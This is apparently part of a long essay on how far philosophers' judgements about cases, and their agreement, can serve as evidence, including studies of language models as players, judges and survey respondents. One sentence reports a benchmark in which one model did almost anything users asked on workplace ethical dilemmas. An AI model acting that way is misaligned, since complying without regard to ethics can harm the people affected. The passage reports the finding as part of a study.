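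People in very different cultures seem to draw Gettier's distinction, and the original evidence of a cultural divide has not held up. Smaller cultural differences may remain. *Authentic and Apparent Evidence Gettier Cases Across American and Indian Nationalities* (Gonnerman, Singh and Toomey) compares Gettier cases in which the person's evidence is genuine with cases in which it only appears to be. People attribute knowledge less often when the evidence is only apparent, but some results differed between the United States and India.

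People within each culture also disagree a good deal. If the majority is right about Paul, 10–30% of individuals are wrong even when the question is favourable. The earlier example of testing the true theory of knowledge on 200 cases assumed an error rate of only 1%. Some of the disagreement is related to personality. Machery and colleagues estimate that if 80% of the least conscientious people deny that Paul knows, only about 60% of the most conscientious people do. Nobody has a good explanation for this, or a reason to think that less conscientious people are better judges of knowledge.

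### The expertise defence

Many philosophers reply that surveys of the public are irrelevant. Nobody tests the reliability of X-rays by showing them to people who have never studied medicine. Philosophers have years of practice with imaginary cases and may be better at noticing which details matter and ignoring the rest. If so, untrained people's errors are weak evidence about the reliability of philosophers' judgements.

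Daily Nous' *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments* points out that this defence is fairly easy to test, because researchers can give philosophers the same cases that caused trouble for everyone else. The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel and the psychologist Fiery Cushman did so twice. Their first study, *Expertise in Moral Reasoning* (2012), found that the order of the cases changed philosophers' moral judgements about as much as other people's.

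Schwitzgebel and Cushman's second study (2015), *Philosophers' biased judgments persist despite training, expertise and reflection*, was a better test of whether expertise makes a difference. It compared 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy with 921 people with graduate degrees in other subjects. Each participant read two cases similar to the trolley cases Singer discussed, in which a runaway boxcar will kill five people. One was always Switch (diverting the boxcar onto a sidetrack where it kills one person). The other was either Push (shoving a hiker into its path) or Drop (pulling a lever to drop a person in front of it). Participants rated each act from 1 (extremely good) to 7 (extremely bad), with 4 as neutral.

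Switch got an average rating of 3.2 from people who read it first and 4.2 from people who had just read Push or Drop. Diverting the boxcar was therefore slightly good or slightly bad, depending on the order. The ratings of Push and Drop moved less. Order also changed how many people gave both acts in a pair the same rating:

| Participants and cases | Same rating, Switch first | Same rating, Switch second |
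|---|---|---|
| Everyone who read Push and Switch | 24% | 45% |
| Everyone who read Drop and Switch | 46% | 70% |
| Philosophy professors specializing in ethics, either pair | 26% | 56% |
| All other philosophers, either pair | 42% | 52% |

Ethicists have debated for decades whether these acts are morally equivalent. The table includes only 99 ethics specialists, and the difference between them and other philosophers was not statistically significant, so it does not show that studying ethics makes people *more* sensitive to order. But the specialists showed no sign of being immune to order effects either.

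The researchers also tested the effect of wording. In one scenario, a disease will kill 800 people. Participants could choose a programme that would save 200 for certain, or one with a 1/4 chance of saving everyone and a 3/4 chance of saving nobody. Other participants read the same options described by how many people would die. Among philosophers, 32% chose the gamble when the options described people being saved, and 79% when they described people dying. For the other academics, the figures were 43% and 83%.

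Half the participants had to wait 15 seconds before answering and were told to think about arguments on both sides and other ways of describing the case. They took about twice as long as the rest, but the order and wording effects were no smaller. The effects were also no smaller among philosophers who knew the cases, considered themselves experts on the issue or said they already had a stable opinion about it.

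A minute or two of thought is far less than the months a philosopher might spend on a paper, but philosophers who said they already had a stable opinion had presumably done some of that thinking before the experiment. The two descriptions of the disease might also differ in meaning. David Mandel suggests that people read "200 people will be saved" as "*at least* 200" and "400 people will die" as "at least 400", which would make the safe programme better in the first wording. Schwitzgebel and Cushman reply that, if so, the wording should have had the same effect whichever version people saw first. Instead, answers to the second scenario shifted towards the answers people usually give to the opposite wording.

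The evidence on general principles is less consistent. The doctrine of double effect holds that it is worse to kill someone as a means of saving others than as a side effect of saving them. In the 2012 study, 62% of philosophers endorsed this doctrine after one order of cases and 46% after the other. In the 2015 study the figures were 59% and 62%, so the effect did not reappear. But the 2015 study also found that philosophers' responses to a different principle, about harming people face to face, varied with whether they had read Push or Drop, so it is unclear whether their principles are more stable than their verdicts on cases.

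Philosophers also judge an act differently depending on whether they imagine doing it themselves or watching someone else do it. Tobia, Buckwalter and Stich found in 2013 that this effect was about as large in philosophers as in other people, but in the opposite direction.

The best evidence for expertise comes from the Gettier cases. Philosophers do unusually well on the Cognitive Reflection Test, which consists of three simple mathematical problems with tempting wrong answers. In the study of Paul and Mary, the odds of giving the standard philosophical verdict were two to three times as high among people who solved all three problems as among those who solved none. Whatever makes people careful with mathematics may also help them judge what Paul knows. But this supports the expertise defence only if the standard verdict is correct, and that is disputed.

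The defence therefore fails for the boxcar and disease scenarios, and remains largely untested for many other cases. Schwitzgebel and Cushman chose moral dilemmas with strong considerations on both sides, and judgements about these are probably easier to shift than the verdict on Smith. They say that their result surprised them, and that they are still inclined to think order must stop mattering much at some level of expertise.

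An order effect is at least easy to correct for once found. A researcher can give half the judges one order and half the other, then average the answers. This would stop order from favouring one side but would not show which of the two ratings, 3.2 or 4.2, was closer to the truth.

### Whether the experiments themselves hold up

Other researchers looked for the cultural difference over Gettier cases and did not find it. A project led by the philosopher Florian Cova tested experimental philosophy more broadly. Twenty teams in eight countries repeated 40 studies, chosen to represent work from 2003 to 2015, and obtained the original result about 70% of the time.

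Three of the failures were studies of differences between demographic groups. In one, the original researchers had found no difference and the new team found one. Such studies were too few to support a general conclusion, but together with the Gettier results they are a reason to be cautious about claims that philosophical judgements vary by culture, age or sex. In the study of Paul and Mary, for example, men and women gave the same answers, although earlier reports had suggested they would not.

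A successful replication shows that people's responses to a case are stable, but not that they are right. For example, the order effect on Switch is a pattern of error that replicates very well.

### Rules of thumb that everyone shares

Timothy Williamson thinks that philosophers should worry less about judgements that vary than about mistakes nearly everyone makes. In *Heuristics*, the first chapter of *Overfitting and Heuristics in Philosophy* (2023), he argues that many verdicts on cases come from heuristics, quick rules of thumb that are reliable enough to be useful but sometimes wrong. One example is sniffing milk to see whether it has gone off. People often use a heuristic without realizing it, and a philosopher who does so may mistake its output for a conceptual truth.

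One of Williamson's examples is the "persistence heuristic", which he sums up as "Small changes don't matter". Suppose Mary was in London when a man wolf-whistled at her, and she then took a step towards him and slapped him. Most people would say she slapped him in London. This isn't stated in the story, and people do sometimes walk out of London, but it would be hopeless to recheck every fact after every step.

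The same rule leads to an ancient paradox. A man with no hair is bald, and it seems that one extra hair can never turn a bald man into one who is not bald. But if we apply this 100,000 times, we conclude that a man with 100,000 hairs is bald, which is false. Each judgement about a single hair seems undeniable, but together they contradict the obvious facts about the two men. A consistency check therefore proves that our judgements contain an error, at least if ordinary logic applies to vague words such as "bald".

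Philosophers have proposed revising logic to avoid this result. Williamson keeps the logic and rejects one of the judgements, so he accepts that a single hair marks the boundary between bald and not bald. Greco (2025) calls him a "paradigmatic bullet biter" in *Overfitting and Heuristics in Philosophy*, a review of the book.

If Williamson is right about heuristics, the agreement across 23 sites about Paul and Mary is weaker evidence for the verdict than it seems. It counts against the worry that only one culture shares Gettier's verdict, but people everywhere could share a heuristic that gives the wrong answer, much as they share optical illusions. Thinking more carefully might not help, because people may just apply the same heuristic more carefully. This would fit the finding that reflection didn't reduce order and wording effects in philosophers, though that finding doesn't prove that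 heuristics caused the effects.

Williamson still thinks philosophers can use imaginary cases, but he wants them to expect errors in their data and choose methods that work despite those errors. *Heuristics in philosophy* (2024) argues that fallible heuristics don't rule out knowledge in philosophy, just as they don't in perception. Scientists, similarly, keep doing experiments even though their instruments sometimes fail.

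### Fitting a theory to mistaken data

In *Overfitting and Degrees of Freedom*, Williamson (2023) says that when a theory conflicts with a judgement about a case, philosophers add a clause to the theory and don't count the extra complexity against it. Statisticians call the corresponding mistake overfitting, which means making a model so flexible that it fits the errors in the data as well as the pattern.

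A small example shows the danger. Suppose that the true relation between two quantities is y = x. A scientist measures y at x = 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4 and gets 0, 1, 3, 3 and 4, so the middle measurement is wrong. There is a curve that passes through all five points:

y = x + x(x − 1)(x − 3)(x − 4)/4

At x = 6, the curve that fits every point predicts that y will be 51, when the right answer is 6. The straight line that fits the data best, y = x + 0.2, misses every point but predicts 6.2. The line also makes the bad measurement easy to spot, because it misses that point by 0.8 and each of the others by only 0.2, whereas the curve passes through them all and so gives no sign of an error.

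With more data, the scientist could repeat the mistake by fitting an even more complicated curve. The successive curves would tend to keep changing without settling on the right answer. Williamson thinks that something similar happens when philosophers revise a definition after every counterexample, and that simpler theories would make the bad judgements easier to spot.

This strengthens Weatherson's case for keeping a simple theory despite some contrary verdicts, because it gives a reason to value simplicity that doesn't rely on the idea of natural properties. But it has a similar weakness, because there is no agreed way to measure the complexity of a philosophical theory. The complexity of a curve can be measured by the number of adjustable quantities in its equation, though Williamson admits that this is only a rough guide even in science, since mathematicians can encode many numbers in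 one.

The book's main application is to theories that distinguish between claims true in exactly the same possible worlds. It seems that a child can believe that 2 + 2 = 4 without believing some difficult theorem, although both are true in every possible world. A simple theory that identifies a claim with the set of worlds where it is true cannot allow this, so many philosophers have adopted finer-grained, or "hyperintensional", theories. According to *Comments on Timothy Williamson’s ‘Overfitting and Heuristics in Philosophy’*, Williamson thinks that faulty data have largely motivated these theories.

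In a discussion at Leiter Reports (2025), a blog about academic philosophy, one reader objected that this is a very rough description of how such theories work, because philosophers of language and linguists do not simply add each awkward verdict to the theory as another adjustable quantity. The objection seems fair for the best theories. A new distinction that explains a wide range of verdicts is different from a list of exceptions, even if both make the theory more complicated.

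The comparison with science is also limited, because testing a philosophical theory on new cases may not reveal its errors. A scientist can expose an overfitted curve by measuring y at x = 6. A philosopher can test a complicated theory of knowledge on new cases, and this would expose a theory that had been fitted to a few careless judgements. But if the original errors came from a heuristic that everyone shares, the verdicts on the new cases may contain the same errors, and a theory that had copied the heuristic would pass. Showing that the heuristic is wrong requires another kind of evidence, such as the contradiction in the case of baldness or a psychological explanation of where the heuristic fails. A defender of the justified-true-belief theory would need similar evidence about Gettier's cases, not just the possibility that the verdict on Smith comes from a faulty rule of thumb.

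### Language models as players and judges

Philosophy students sometimes play a game in which one person defines a concept, another offers a counterexample, and the first repairs the definition. In *The Counterexample Game*, Drucker and Mahowald (2026) had language models play it. Drucker, a philosopher at the University of Texas at Austin, wrote simple starting definitions of ten nouns and ten verbs, such as "A person you like who also likes you" for "friend". One copy of a model then proposed a counterexample, another copy revised the definition, and the process repeated. The copy revising the definition was told not to change the subject, make the definition trivial or merely list exceptions.

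In the first of two versions, Claude Opus 4.5 took both roles for ten rounds, with six separate runs for each concept. In the second, the program chose at random among Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.0 Flash at each step for 50 rounds. In half the runs the models received all the earlier rounds, and in the other half they received only the current definition. The models completed 7,200 rounds in total.

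Claude Opus 4.5 also judged the results. It accepted a counterexample if the definition wrongly included or excluded something. To check its judgements, the two researchers and three philosophy graduate students rated 60 counterexamples from the early rounds of the games that Opus had played against itself.

The human raters accepted 32% of the counterexamples on average, and Opus accepted 60%. Five raters and 60 items make 300 pairs of a human verdict and a model verdict, and the published figures imply that they divide as follows:

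| | Opus accepted | Opus rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Human accepted | 84 | 12 |
| Human rejected | 96 | 108 |

If we count the human verdicts as correct, Opus wrongly accepted 96 of 204 bad counterexamples (47%) and wrongly rejected 12 of 96 good ones (12.5%). The human rater agreed with 90% of its rejections but less than half of its acceptances, so Opus behaved like a partial verifier that is much better at ruling counterexamples out than at confirming them.

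However, the human raters also disagreed with one another. Two raters who both reject most counterexamples will often agree by luck, so researchers use a measure called Cohen's kappa, which corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and a kappa of 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. Suppose that two raters each accept 32% of the items and agree on 68% of them. By chance they would both accept 0.32² of the items and both reject 0.68², so they would agree on about 56.5%. Kappa is then (0.68 − 0.565) / (1 − 0.565), or roughly 0.26. Among the ten pairs of human raters, kappa ranged from 0.10 to 0.38, with an average of about 0.27. Between Opus and individual humans, the average was about 0.33, and between Opus and the humans' majority verdict, kappa was 0.42.

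The model agreed with a typical human rater about as well as the humans agreed with one another, although it was much more lenient. Drucker and Mahowald take this as evidence of a real difference between good and bad counterexamples that raters can detect. They are right, but agreement was so low that a trainer who relied on one person's verdicts would also teach the model a good deal of that person's taste.

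All five humans and Opus agreed on some items. They accepted a stressed professional poker player as a counterexample to "A game is an activity done for fun", and rejected the claim that a rural family's nearest neighbour, two miles away, is not in "close proximity", because two miles can be close in the countryside. But four of the five humans rejected children's make-believe as an example of a game without fixed rules, while Opus accepted it, citing developmental psychologists and game theorists.

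Other disagreements were about the definition more than the case. One definition of "accuse" was "to say someone did something wrong", and the counterexample was a mother who tells her child, "You left the milk out again." Three raters accepted the counterexample. One thought the mother was accusing the child and the definition correctly covered this. The fifth pointed out that the definition could mean either saying that someone did something that is in fact wrong or saying that what they did was wrong. A clearer definition might have removed this disagreement without changing anyone's view about the mother.

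### What happened over fifty rounds

In the mixed games, the share of counterexamples that Opus accepted fell from 48% at the start to 9% at the end. Definitions grew from an average of 11 words to 95 and became lists of special cases despite the instructions. Their rated accuracy rose slightly during the first two rounds and then stayed level, and seeing the earlier rounds didn't help.

The falling acceptance rate probably doesn't mean that the definitions were getting closer to correct. A correct definition would have no valid counterexamples, but if the definitions had been improving, their accuracy ratings should have kept rising too. The 95-word definitions look more like Williamson's overfitted curves. Some definitions also reversed earlier changes. In the games that Opus played against itself, the requirement that an expert understand the principles of a subject was added and removed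 about four times per run.

This interpretation depends on Opus's ratings, because no human rated the accuracy of the definitions. Opus also judged its own work in half the experiment, and its leniency suggests that the true rates of valid counterexamples were lower than the reported ones. The fall from 48% to 9% is probably more reliable than either figure, if Opus was about equally lenient throughout.

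The results are also weak evidence about the best models available now. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash were already old when the paper appeared, and more capable models have followed Opus 4.5. Capability does seem to matter, since Opus accepted 69% of its own first counterexamples, compared with 48% of first counterexamples in the mixed games. The gap between the paper's overall figures, 36% and 21%, exaggerates the effect of ability, because the mixed games ran for five times as many rounds and later counterexamples were usually worse. But even when Opus was responding to its own definitions, the acceptance rate fell quickly, to between 17% and 30% in the second half of its ten rounds.

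There is also no human score for comparison. Philosophers have improved some definitions over decades, but they did not have to produce 50 counterexamples in a row to a definition of "neighbour". Some of the concepts may also be clusters of related cases with no exact definition, as Ludwig Wittgenstein argued about games. If so, a player looking for an exact definition would keep finding exceptions forever.

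The rules of the experiment made the task harder by requiring the second model to revise the definition after every counterexample, good or bad. Opus, the judge, accepted only 21% of the counterexamples in the mixed games, so about four out of five revisions answered an objection that it rejected. A human player would often reply that the case is not a counterexample and leave the definition alone. The experiment could include this step by letting Opus discard the counterexamples it rejects. On the 60 items that people rated, this would have raised the share that a typical human accepts from 32% to 47%, so more than half of the remaining revisions would still have answered bad counterexamples.

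## When agreement among philosophers counts as evidence

One person's verdict on a counterexample is a poor guide, and an obvious remedy is to ask more people. In 1785 the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, worked out when this helps, in a result now called Condorcet's jury theorem. Suppose a group votes on a question with two possible answers, one of which is right. If every voter has the same chance of being right, that chance is above 50%, and their errors are independent, then a majority vote becomes more reliable as the group grows.

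If each voter is right 60% of the time, a majority vote among three is right about 65% of the time, among 11 about 75%, and among 101 about 98%. If voters are usually wrong, adding more of them makes the majority less reliable. When each is right only 40% of the time, a majority vote among 101 is right about 2% of the time.

Agreement among most philosophers is evidence for an answer only if philosophers do better than chance on that question, and there are usually no known correct answers to check this against. Repeated votes among slave-owners on whether slavery was wrong, for example, would not have brought them any closer to the truth.

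### How shared errors shrink a panel

The theorem's other condition, independence, is easy to violate without noticing. Take two experts who are each right 60% of the time. If their errors are independent, both are wrong on 16% of questions. If their errors have a correlation of 0.1, on a scale where 0 means no connection and 1 means that they always err together, both are wrong on 18.4%. Few people would spot the difference, but it matters a great deal in a large group. For n experts, any two of whom have errors with correlation ρ, the equivalent number of independent experts is

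n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

With 100 experts and a correlation of 0.1, the effective number of independent experts is 100 / 10.9, or about nine. If each is right 60% of the time, a majority of nine independent experts would be right about 73% of the time, compared with 98% for 100 independent experts. The 73% is approximate because the formula strictly describes the precision of an average. Adding more experts hardly helps, because the effective number can never exceed 1/ρ, which is ten here, so even ten thousand such experts are equivalent to fewer than ten independent ones.

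Correlation also changes how much a majority should affect our confidence. By Bayes' rule, each independent vote from someone who is right 60% of the time multiplies the odds on their answer by 0.6/0.4, or 1.5, and votes on opposite sides cancel. If 100 such experts split 60 to 40, the 20 surplus votes put the odds on the majority's answer at 1.5²⁰, or about 3,300 to 1. Agreement among 60% of philosophers doesn't justify that much confidence. If correlation makes the 100 votes worth only nine independent ones, the surplus is worth fewer than two votes and the odds are about 2 to 1.

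Philosophers' errors could be correlated for several reasons. Students learn from the same teachers and read the same classic papers. Some views become fashionable, and work that takes them for granted is easier to publish. Departments may hire people who share their assumptions. People also choose their field, often with opinions about it already formed.

### What professional philosophers believe

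The best data on philosophers' opinions come from the two PhilPapers surveys, run by the philosophers David Bourget and David Chalmers. In 2009, they put 30 questions to 931 philosophers from 99 departments. *Philosophers on Philosophy* (Bourget and Chalmers 2023) reports the second survey, which they ran in 2020 with 100 questions. They invited 7,685 philosophers, most in English-speaking countries, and 1,785 (23%) completed at least 50 questions. The percentages below count everyone who accepted an answer or leaned towards it.

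| Question | Most popular answer | Next |
|---|---|---|
| Are any adult humans conscious? | Yes, 95% | No, 0.2% |
| Is abortion in the first three months permissible? | Yes, 82% | No, 13% |
| Is there an external world that we can know about? | Yes, 80% | It depends on minds (idealism), 7% |
| Would you enter a machine that gave you a life of ideal experiences? | No, 77% | Yes, 13% |
| Is capital punishment permissible? | No, 75% | Yes, 18% |
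| Is it permissible to eat meat in ordinary circumstances? | Yes, 48% | No, 45% |
| Is time travel possible in principle? | Yes, 42% | No, 41% |
| Is the meaning of life subjective or objective? | Subjective, 33% | Objective, 32% |

The near-unanimous answers about consciousness and the external world add little, because hardly anyone outside philosophy disagrees. The agreement on abortion and capital punishment is more interesting, since the public is divided on both. Philosophers are split almost evenly on eating meat, the question in the table closest to the one about experimenting on pigs, so a trainer who rewarded the majority's answer would be relying on a lead of three percentage points.

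Philosophers agree more about rejecting the justified-true-belief theory of knowledge than about what should replace it. Only 24% accept the theory, which Gettier attacked, while 32% favour some other analysis and 31% think that knowledge has no analysis. We would expect this pattern if philosophers' methods were better at eliminating theories than at confirming them.

The 77% who didn't complete the survey might hold different views. Specialists in metaphysics and epistemology were over-represented by about half, and men replied more often than women. When Bourget and Chalmers reweighted the answers to correct for this, few results moved by more than three percentage points. The largest change was in the share who think true contradictions are impossible, which fell from 54% to 45% among those who got that question in their first 50. But reweighting corrects only for differences the researchers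 could measure.

### How opinion moved in eleven years

Bourget and Chalmers compared the two surveys using 648 replies from departments similar to those in the first. One of the largest changes was in support for classical logic, the standard system in textbooks, which fell from 52% to 40%. Support for non-classical logics rose only from 15% to 17%, and most of the remaining shift was to "other". The 2020 form made it easier to choose several answers, and this comparison counts such replies as "other", so the redesign may explain part of the fall.

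If philosophers were converging, the leading answer should usually have pulled further ahead. On the 21 questions in the comparison that had two main answers, the gap between them widened on eight and narrowed on 13. It widened most on whether we can know anything without relying on experience, where the lead for "yes" grew from 53 points to 61. The leading answer changed on two questions. One was whether aesthetic value is objective, where a narrow majority for "objective" among those who chose a side became a virtual tie. These results show no sign of a general movement towards agreement, though many of the changes are small enough to be noise, the new form may have narrowed some gaps, and eleven years is a short time in philosophy.

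Bourget and Chalmers also looked at people in the 2009 target group who answered again in 2020. Most views gained or lost less than two points among them, which the researchers take as support for the common impression that philosophers seldom change their minds. But these are net changes, so they support that impression less than they seem to. If 20 people abandoned physicalism, the view that the mind is wholly physical, and 20 others adopted it, the total would not change.

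The same comparison shows that a view can gain support in a field without gaining it among the people already there. Support for the view that some knowledge is independent of experience rose in the departments but fell slightly among the people who answered both times. The increase therefore came from those who had joined the departments or had not answered before. They might have had better arguments or different teachers.

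There is other evidence of shared influence. Philosophers with doctorates from British universities are more likely than others to hold that knowledge has no analysis. Williamson, who defends this view, has taught at Oxford for decades. American philosophers are more likely than others to think capital punishment permissible, and younger philosophers are more likely to think it wrong to eat any animal products. The right answer cannot depend on where or when a philosopher was born. These correlations are weak, between about 0.18 and 0.27, but comparing groups within the profession cannot detect an influence that affects all of them equally.

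### Specialists and the people who choose to specialize

Perhaps we should count only the experts on each question. This makes the most difference in the philosophy of religion. Leaving out "other" answers, Bourget and Chalmers found that 78% of specialists in that field believe in God or lean that way, compared with 17% of other philosophers. Among the specialists, 74% chose design as the explanation for the universe's apparent fine-tuning for life, compared with 13% of the rest.

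One explanation is that the arguments for God's existence are better than most philosophers realize, and that only specialists have studied them properly. The other is that believers are more likely to choose the subject. In a group of 170 theist and 830 atheist philosophers, if 30% of the theists and 1.7% of the atheists specialized in religion, the field would have about 51 theists and 14 atheists. It would be 78% theist even if nobody had changed their mind.

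Selection on this scale is plausible. Someone who believes in God has a strong reason to care whether the arguments work, while someone who thinks the question was settled long ago will probably write about something else. But self-selection doesn't show that the specialists are wrong, and they may know the arguments better than anyone. Bourget and Chalmers point out that their data don't show whether specializing changes people's views or their views lead them to specialize. To find out, researchers would have to record people's views before they chose a field and again after years of study.

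Selection seems less likely to explain everything in decision theory. In Newcomb's problem, a very reliable predictor has put a million dollars in a closed box if it predicted that you would take only that box, and nothing if it predicted that you would also take an open box containing $1,000. Whatever is already in the closed box, taking both gets you $1,000 more than taking only the closed one. But people who take only the closed box usually get the million. Of the specialists who chose an answer, 23% would take one box, compared with 46% of other philosophers. It is hard to imagine that many people enter decision theory because they already favor taking both boxes, but they could have picked up the view from their teachers.

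Some specialists seem committed to the importance of their own subject. Aestheticians are more likely than others to think that aesthetic value is objective (75% against 53%), and metaphysicians are more likely to think that questions about what exists have deep answers. But specialists in metaphilosophy are more likely than others to say that there is no philosophical knowledge (12% against 4%).

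Expertise doesn't always bring agreement. Among those who chose a side, 73% of philosophers outside logic prefer classical logic, compared with only 54% of logicians. Epistemologists are divided about whether the standards for "knowing" something shift with the conversation, while most philosophers in other fields accept that they do. Outsiders may agree on these questions because they learned one standard view and have not studied the objections to it, in which case their larger majority is probably worse evidence than the specialists' closer split.

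### Disagreement among equals

Many philosophers know that equally intelligent and well-read colleagues reject their views. Epistemologists debate whether this should lower these philosophers' confidence. In a standard example from David Christensen, two friends split a restaurant bill in their heads. They have eaten together many times and are equally good at arithmetic. One calculates that each person owes $43, and the other gets $45. It seems that both should now be much less confident, and that neither may treat their own answer as proof that the other made a mistake.

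Conciliationists think philosophers are in much the same position. Suppose one philosopher is 90% confident that physicalism is true, and an equally capable colleague who has read the same arguments is only 10% confident. If neither has independent reason to think the other is more likely to be mistaken, each should move towards the other's view, perhaps all the way to 50%. If philosophers did this for every question in the survey, they would have little confidence about most of the questions they work on.

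Defenders of the steadfast view reply that the arguments are evidence too. If one of the two colleagues has assessed the arguments correctly, that person has good reason to hold firm and the other does not, even though both feel equally sure. Thomas Kelly illustrates the problem with simply splitting the difference. In his example, the evidence counts against a claim, but two people misread it, and one becomes 70% confident in the claim and the other 90%. Averaging would put them both at 80%. It would be strange if this made them reasonable, since the evidence still counts against the claim.

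Conciliationism also faces a problem of self-reference. Many able philosophers reject the view, so conciliationists who follow their own rule should lose confidence in it. Adam Elga responds that a method for weighing opinions has to exempt itself, or it would give contradictory instructions. The exemption removes the contradiction, but an opponent can fairly ask why only this disputed view deserves one.

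Many philosophers would also question whether at least one party to a disagreement must have reasoned badly. In the 2020 survey, 70% accepted that two people with the same evidence can rationally disagree, and 19% denied it. If the majority is right, two colleagues can disagree without either having made a mistake in reasoning. This would make it easier to keep one's view when a colleague disagrees, but it would also mean that even perfect reasoners might never agree.

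The steadfast reply seems right for someone who can follow the arguments and check where the other person went wrong, but it doesn't help someone who has to judge from outside. A trainer who can't tell which of two philosophers assessed the arguments correctly can only go by their track records and how many other philosophers agree with each.

If philosophers did follow the conciliationists' advice, their agreement would be weaker evidence for an outsider. Suppose a hundred philosophers learned one another's opinions and all moved to the average. They would agree perfectly, but nobody would have found a new argument, and their matching opinions would contain no more information than the original average. Anyone who wants to use a panel as a verifier should therefore collect its members' judgements before they confer. The members can still discuss the arguments afterwards, since this may expose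 mistakes, but their later judgements won't be independent.

### Taking a philosopher's word for it

Most people will believe a chemist who tells them the atomic number of gold, but it seems odd to email a moral philosopher to ask whether one may steal from the rich to give to the poor, and simply adopt the answer. Some philosophers conclude that philosophy differs in kind from other subjects, perhaps because its claims are neither true nor false, or because it aims at something other than knowledge. A less drastic explanation is that a second philosopher would probably have given a different answer, so it would be arbitrary to believe whichever one happened to reply.

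Ross, in *Are Philosophers Absurd?*, accepts this point about the big questions but defends relying on testimony about smaller ones. Philosophers often work in research programmes whose members share methods and assumptions. For example, a welfare economist and a philosopher who both judge policies by their effect on total well-being can rely on each other's analysis of a health programme without first refuting every rival moral theory. Few people could finish a large project if they had to check every step themselves. Scientists rely on each other in the same way, and Ross argues that philosophy differs from science less than it seems to.

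Agreement among philosophers is persuasive evidence for results that state their assumptions. A reader who rejects total utilitarianism can still learn from an expert what it implies. Experts can miss errors, however, and other philosophers relied on a published proof of one of Arrhenius's theorems that contained a mistake until Thomas repaired it. Agreement is weaker evidence that the assumptions themselves are true. If 50 members of a programme all started from the same premise, their later agreement gives almost no further support to that premise.

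Ross goes further and argues that a research community could *know* the answer to a big question while the rest of the profession disagrees. If its methods are reliable, rival schools need not undermine that knowledge. Someone who learned biology at a good school knows that species evolve, even if they could easily have gone to a creationist school instead. That may be right, but it doesn't help an outsider tell which community has the knowledge. Ross admits that any particular philosopher is rather unlikely to be in the right camp.

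Agreement can also spread without anyone taking a claim on trust. Alison Hills distinguishes testimony from what she calls propagation, in which a person hears an argument and comes to see its force for themselves. Philosophers accepted Gettier's cases by propagation. Each reader who considered the case of Smith's coins and decided that he lacked knowledge made a new judgement, which has some value as evidence. But these judgements were not fully independent, because everyone read the same story and most already knew what verdict to expect.

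### Agreement among language models

Several studies have put philosophical questions to language models. Northeastern University's *What Philosophical Views do AIs Take?* describes how the philosopher David Freeborn gave the 2020 survey to a range of models. The models often agreed with one another on questions that divide philosophers, even though their developers advertise them as having very different outlooks. They also sometimes differed from human opinion, such as by tending to reject eating meat, which the largest group of philosophers accepts.

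Models could agree in this way just by giving the most common answer in their training data. *How different LLMs answered PhilPapers 2020 survey*, an informal test from January 2025, asked five models how they would answer if they had opinions. One model gave the most popular answers among philosophers on time, truth, vagueness, zombies and the trolley problem. Its answer on time was the B-theory, on which no moment is objectively the present, and only 38% of philosophers favour it. If every model chose the most popular answer, they would all agree on a view that most philosophers don't hold. Choosing popular answers can't fully explain the agreement, since it wouldn't produce the models' answers about meat. Freeborn suggests that training data and developers' standing instructions may both play a part, and is wary of calling the answers beliefs.

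*Worldviews in Large Language Models* (2026) gave models a broader questionnaire, with 42 forced-choice questions covering 119 positions. The models agreed on around half, including that the highest state of consciousness transcends the ego. Nobody has given the same questionnaire to a comparable sample of people, so we can't tell whether this much agreement is unusual. Either way, it would be rash to treat the models' shared answer about the ego as a discovery about consciousness.

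Other researchers have asked models to imitate philosophers. In *Can Machines Philosophize?* (2025), a model played the part of physicists and philosophers of science and rated 30 statements about whether science describes reality. Its average ratings were similar to those of 535 real experts. Matching the variety of views behind an average is harder. In *The Collapse of Heterogeneity in Silicon Philosophers*, Shi and Haupt (2026) gave seven models the professional profiles of 277 real philosophers and asked how each philosopher would answer the PhilPapers questions. The real answers to a question had 1.4 to 2.4 times as much variance as the simulated ones.

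Even a sensible forecaster would produce some of this uniformity. Knowing only that a woman specializes in the philosophy of religion, one should guess that she believes in God, because 78% of such specialists do. Making the best guess for everyone in the field would give 100% theists. Shi and Haupt also set the models to give their most likely answer every time, which reduces variety further. But some of the models' guesses were mere stereotypes. Four of the seven models strongly associated the philosophy of biology with the theory that a person is a biological organism, although the 2020 survey found no such tendency among specialists in that field.

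Measuring agreement is harder when models write freely. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) reported that different models give strikingly similar answers to open-ended requests. When asked for a metaphor about time, for example, many wrote that time is a river. The researchers converted each answer into a list of numbers representing its meaning and calculated how close the lists were. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026) objects that two answers to the same request will score as similar even if their ideas differ. A metaphor comparing time to a river and one comparing it to a thief are both short English texts about time. Such pairs already score about 0.7, so a high score alone does not show that the models had the same idea. A study of agreement on philosophical essays would need a similar baseline for essays whose ideas differ.

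*Language Models Agree With Each Other, Not With Readers* (2026) avoids part of this problem by comparing choices, with human readers as a baseline. On a task with no correct answer, the models agreed with one another several times more than they agreed with the readers. None of the 18 model set-ups agreed with readers more than readers agreed with each other. Consulting several models is therefore not like consulting several groups of people.

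Models can also diverge sharply when developers train them differently. The Decoder's *Same prompt, different morals* reports on Philosophy Bench, in which Benedict Brady tested models on 100 ethical dilemmas at work, such as a doctor who wants to bypass the rules to enrol a child in a cancer study. Anthropic's Claude refused tasks rather than lie, while xAI's Grok did almost anything users asked. These results are compatible with the surveys' because the scenarios test what models do, while the surveys test which positions they endorse. Together, they suggest that both agreement and disagreement among models may depend more on developers' choices than on the merits of the arguments. Brady scored the responses by a majority vote of three models, which might also share errors.

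None of these studies measures how strongly models' errors on philosophical questions are correlated, which would require knowing the right answers. If the correlation were 0.5, a trainer who rewarded answers on which ten models agreed would be relying on the equivalent of fewer than two independent models, by the formula above.

Developers could get better evidence by controlling what the models read. They could train several models only on text written before Gettier's 1963 paper, show them the justified-true-belief theory, and see whether the models find counterexamples like Gettier's. Models that did could not have copied Gettier, but they might still have copied Bertrand Russell, who in 1948 described a man who looks at a stopped clock and happens to get the right time.

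## Whether philosophy has made progress

If philosophers' checks catch errors, refuted theories should lose support over time and the surviving ones should gain it. The two surveys showed no general shift of this kind, but they were only eleven years apart. Philosophers who look at longer periods disagree about whether philosophy has advanced at all. The dispute matters for training because the history of philosophy is also a large stock of arguments that people have tested for decades.

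### Chalmers's thesis

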